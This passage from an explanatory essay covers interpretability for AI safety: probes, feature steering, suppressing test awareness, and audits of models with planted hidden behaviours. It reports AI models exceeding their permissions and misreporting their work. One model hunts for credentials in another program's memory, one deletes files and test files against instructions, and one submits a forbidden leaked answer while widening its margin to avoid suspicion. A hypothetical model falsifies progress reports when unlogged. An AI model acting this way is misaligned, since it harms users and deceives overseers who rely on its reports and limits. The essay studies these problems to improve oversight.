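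Dictionary features did worse than the plain probe partly because the dictionary had lost information. When the team trained a plain probe on the dictionary's reconstruction of the activity, its AUROC fell by only 0.002 on familiar data but by 0.048 on unfamiliar data. Training the dictionary further on conversations closed about half the gap between dictionary features and the plain probe. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* also finds no consistent advantage for dictionary features over simple baselines. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) reports more mixed results for probes that detect whether a question is answerable, and the performance of both kinds of probe varied a lot between datasets.

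Interactions that occur before the layer a probe reads mostly don't interfere with the probe. Suppose the dangerous case is that exactly one of two features is active. No weighted sum of the two features can separate this case from the others, so a linear probe that reads only those features will fail. But if the network itself uses this combination, a later layer may represent it with its own direction, which a linear probe can read.

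A broad label can be a bigger problem because it may cover several different properties. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that one general probe for deception raised accuracy by 0.032, on the same scale as AUROC. Choosing the best probe for each type of deception after the fact raised it by 0.108. Getting the larger gain in practice requires knowing in advance which type to look for.

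### Changing behaviour

A direction that detects a property well may work poorly for changing it. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes a feature that perfectly detected whether a certain name played a certain role in a prompt, even when the prompt was reworded. However, removing the feature affected the model's output less after the rewording. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compares two ways of finding a direction in Llama-3.1-8B, training a classifier and taking the difference between average activities. For deception and for awareness of high stakes, the classifier was better for detection and the difference was better for steering. For sycophancy, the pattern reversed.

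A direction in the model's activations can be used to detect a behaviour as long as the two occur together. Steering changes the activations, and its effect depends on how later layers process that change, so interactions in those layers matter a great deal.

Anthropic describes an example of this in the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks. A user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model lacked the credentials to sign it. When it reported this, the user replied that the model had managed before. The model then searched the computer for credentials and finally tried to extract them from another program's memory. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was most active when the model suggested tools for reading that memory.

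The researchers generated new continuations of this episode while adding or subtracting the feature's direction at different strengths. Subtracting it reduced the search for credentials because the model no longer considered the risky approach and worked on the task by ordinary means. Adding it also reduced the search, but because the model often called the task unsafe and refused to continue.

The blog Astral Codex Ten reports that the model became even more aggressive when Anthropic blocked the features for security risks and unsafe code, but the steering experiment in the system card found the opposite. Anthropic concludes that such features promote bad actions in some contexts and, by making the model more aware of the risk, inhibit them in others. Suppressing them could therefore backfire in some contexts, but the credential episode is not an example of this.

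A simple model shows how amplifying and suppressing a feature can have the same effect. Suppose a feature of strength s adds s to the tendency to take the risky action, but above s = 1 it also adds 2(s − 1) to the tendency to refuse. The net tendency to act is then s up to s = 1, and s − 2(s − 1) = 2 − s above it. Starting from s = 1, any change makes the action less likely. Starting from 0.5, amplifying the feature slightly makes the action more likely, and starting from 1.5, suppressing it slightly does.

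The effect of steering thus depends on the model's starting state. If researchers chose an episode because the model misbehaved in it, the model may well start near the peak of misbehaviour, where steering in either direction reduces it. Success there is therefore weak evidence that steering would work in other episodes. Anthropic found that, in some other settings, moderate amplification made misbehaviour more common and stronger amplification made it rarer.

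Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a similar curve in Qwen3-1.7B. When they asked the model about itself, 87.5% of its answers contained a disclaimer about being an AI. Strongly amplifying the feature labelled as AI disclaimers reduced that share to zero. They also found that steering sometimes cut the variety of words to a third of normal without standard checks for broken output detecting any damage.

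A direction can also affect behaviour through steps that its name does not suggest. Anthropic collected coding sessions in which Mythos Preview had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files. It cut off each session just before the destructive act and generated new continuations with an earlier version of the model. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made destructive acts more common, while steering towards frustration or paranoia made them rarer. Steering towards the calmer emotions reduced deliberation before acting, and deliberation generally made destructive acts less likely.

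The same system card contains more direct evidence that a feature's effect depends on the rest of the network. Anthropic compared versions of the model from different stages of its later training and found that the causal effects of individual features often changed between them. Researchers therefore could not explain a change in behaviour just by showing that a feature had become more or less active. They sometimes had more success searching the training data for phrases or commands that appeared in the unwanted behaviour. A steering direction tested on one version of a model needs testing again on the next.

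Steering can still work when a behaviour has a narrow and recent cause. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), researchers gave two models hidden objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand. Suppressing the corresponding features reduced the expression of these objectives from 100% to zero.

### Suppressing awareness of tests

Anthropic also suppressed representations of being tested in an early version of Mythos Preview, as it had in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers contrasted pairs of prompts to derive three directions, one for recognising a test, one for being monitored, and one for behaving differently when observed. They subtracted each direction at roughly the greatest strength that did not produce garbled text. As controls, they used directions from unrelated contrasts, such as a train arriving versus leaving.

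Subtracting the test-related directions moderately increased misaligned behaviour, with the largest increase in helping people misuse the model. Deception rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it, and the effects on power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. Misaligned behaviour was still less common than in the unaltered Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

How reassuring this is depends on how much of the model's awareness of being tested the subtraction removed. Astral Codex Ten points out that it could have been 1% or 100%. The model mentioned tests less often, but it could have remained aware of them without saying so. The three directions may also interact. If each partly compensates when another is removed, subtracting one at a time, as in Anthropic's published comparison, could leave most of the awareness in place.

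### Explaining an incident

Interactions are easier to handle when researchers investigate a single incident, because they need to test only the features active on one prompt, and their findings don't have to apply to other prompts.

Features can help establish what happened and in what order. In one Mythos Preview episode, the instructions forbade the model to read database records that contained the answer to its task. While working on another problem, it wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests it found the answer by accident. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active. The model then submitted the leaked value and widened its stated margin of error to avoid suspicion.

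The system card also shows that a list of features can be incomplete. In another episode, the model deleted a test file after being told not to modify test files. Anthropic examined this with an *activation verbaliser*, a model trained to describe another model's activity in words. Its descriptions referred to a grader at about 10% of the positions in the text, although the model under study never mentioned grading in writing. The feature dictionary showed signs of rule-breaking but no features related to a grader, perhaps because it was too small to include one. However, a verbaliser's descriptions can contain invented details, and Anthropic did not test whether the internal activity related to grading affected the model's behaviour.

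When an outcome requires several causes together, it may be impossible to divide responsibility among them. When the model searched for credentials, features for persisting after failure were active alongside features for risk, and Anthropic speculates that the drive to complete the task outweighed the model's assessment of the danger. If the search required both this drive and a belief that the credentials were within reach, removing either would have prevented it, so each would count as fully responsible, as with the sweet pea's colour factors.

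A plausible explanation of dangerous behaviour also doesn't guarantee a way to prevent it. Anthropic reports that the later Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions, and that internal analyses indicated it was aware that it was overstepping.

### Showing that a dangerous mechanism is absent

Suppose feature T is active when a model detects that nobody is logging its actions, and feature G is active when the model is acting to keep its project from being cancelled. Neither feature causes harm alone, but when both are active, the model falsifies its progress report.

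Now suppose each feature is active on one prompt in 1,000, independently of the other, so both are active on one in a million.

- Removing T from a prompt on which G is inactive changes nothing, and neither does removing G from a prompt on which T is inactive.
- Averaged over all prompts, removing T prevents one falsified report per million prompts, which any ranking of features by average effect would place near the bottom.
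- In a test of 100,000 random prompts, there is a 90% chance that the combination never occurs.
- If the model answers a billion prompts a day, it will falsify about 1,000 reports a day.

The separate effects of T and G explain only about 0.2% of the variance in harm, according to the formula derived earlier for two jointly necessary variants. An additive model could therefore fit the network's behaviour very well overall and still account for almost none of the variation in harm.

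If researchers see no harm in n random tests, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate of harm is below about 3/n. With 100,000 tests, this limit is 30 per million, which is 30 times the actual rate in the example. The limit applies only to prompts like those tested. For example, if nobody logs the model's actions in half of its real work, the combination will occur once in 2,000 prompts.

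Knowing half of the combination makes the search much easier. A researcher who suspects T can force it to be active on 5,000 prompts and should then see about five falsified reports. Testing 10,000 features that look relevant to safety in this way would take 50 million runs, and testing all 34 million features in a large dictionary would take 170 billion. But if the behaviour required a third feature, as rare as the other two, forcing T to be active would produce only one falsified report per million prompts, and the same search would almost certainly miss it. The search also depends on the dictionary containing T and on forced activity having the same effect as natural activity.

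### Audits of models with planted behaviours

Researchers test auditing methods by training a model to have a hidden behaviour and asking auditors to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of auditing tools described here so far. It used 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's interests, and trained further not to confess it. The auditor, an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

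The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts using ordinary conversation alone. The best tools raised this to between 52 and 58% without looking inside the model, by using another language model to write many varied prompts, such as incomplete texts for the target to continue. Tools that read or altered the model's activity raised the average success rate on the easiest group of models from 40.2 to 46.9%, but made the agent slightly worse on models with stronger training against confession. Steering towards honesty lowered the overall rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models confessed to faults they did not have, which misled the agent.

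Dictionary features helped little overall, but were useful in some cases. For example, one group of models was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The agent discovered this in one of 16 attempts without extra tools and in eight of 16 with dictionary features, which pointed it towards AI policy. Other tools did better still, with up to 15 successes in 16 attempts.

The behaviour most like a trigger combined with a goal was harder to find with internal tools. Some models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. None of the internal tools helped the agent find this behaviour. The agent found it in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts when it used a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, because the model then produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, which was the trigger.

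Human audits have also had mixed results. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 exercise in which three of four teams found a hidden objective, and another in which auditors without access to the models' internals could not identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) planted behaviours with a known structure. They trained 720 versions of Gemma 2 2B to answer yes or no according to a rule that used one to four of ten facts in the prompt. A rule might require, for example, low oversight, no logging and a risk above 70. Some versions also learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to explain it falsely, and some were not trained to explain it. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and the output of at most one tool, then tried to predict other decisions by that model.

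When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any internal method. When they did not, methods that estimate how a small change to each part of the input would affect the answer improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Dictionary features and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that the outputs of many internal methods mostly reflected which facts the model had read, rather than which ones had determined its decision. The rules involved interactions, but each gave a yes for roughly half of all inputs, so they should have been easier to find than a rule triggered only by a rare combination of facts.

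Planted behaviours may differ from those that arise in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training tends to change a small, readable part of a model's activity, which could make their models unrealistically easy to audit. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also notes that nobody knows whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours will help with natural ones.

### What partial evidence can support

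Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't need to find every true feature of a model, because an imperfect understanding would be very worthwhile if it helped to show, for instance, that a model was only pretending to be aligned. Genetic loci have similarly helped drug developers who didn't know the complete pathways. But developers can test a drug in patients before relying on it, whereas researchers can't test a safeguard if they can't produce the behaviour it is meant to guard against.

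Several fallible methods can be much better than one, provided they fail in different cases. If three methods each miss 40% of dangerous models and their failures are independent, all three will miss only 6.4% (0.4³). But if all three test a model on the same prompts, and those prompts never activate the dangerous combination, all three will miss it. Methods that use different kinds of evidence, such as searches of the training data and monitoring after release, are less likely to miss the same models.

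Agreement between methods is informative even when each is unreliable. Anthropic used a probe and an activation verbaliser to look for signs that Mythos Preview was aware of being tested without saying so. The probe was noisy and its results correlated only weakly with the verbaliser's, but the researchers were more confident in cases that both flagged.

Evidence of this kind can support claims with a stated scope. A company could reasonably claim that a monitor catches a certain share of a known type of deception on traffic like its test data, or that subtracting a direction makes a behaviour rarer in the situations tested. It could claim that, in a particular incident, the model represented information as forbidden before using it. If several different searches found no dangerous mechanism, the company could lower its estimate of the chance that one exists. The size of that reduction should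 depend on how likely the searches were to find such a mechanism if it existed. The company could not rule one out, because the searches cover only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations.

The amount of evidence needed also depends on what a model could do if that evidence were wrong. In its risk report for Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It judged that these errors did not pose significant safety risks at that model's level of capability, but that the same rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.
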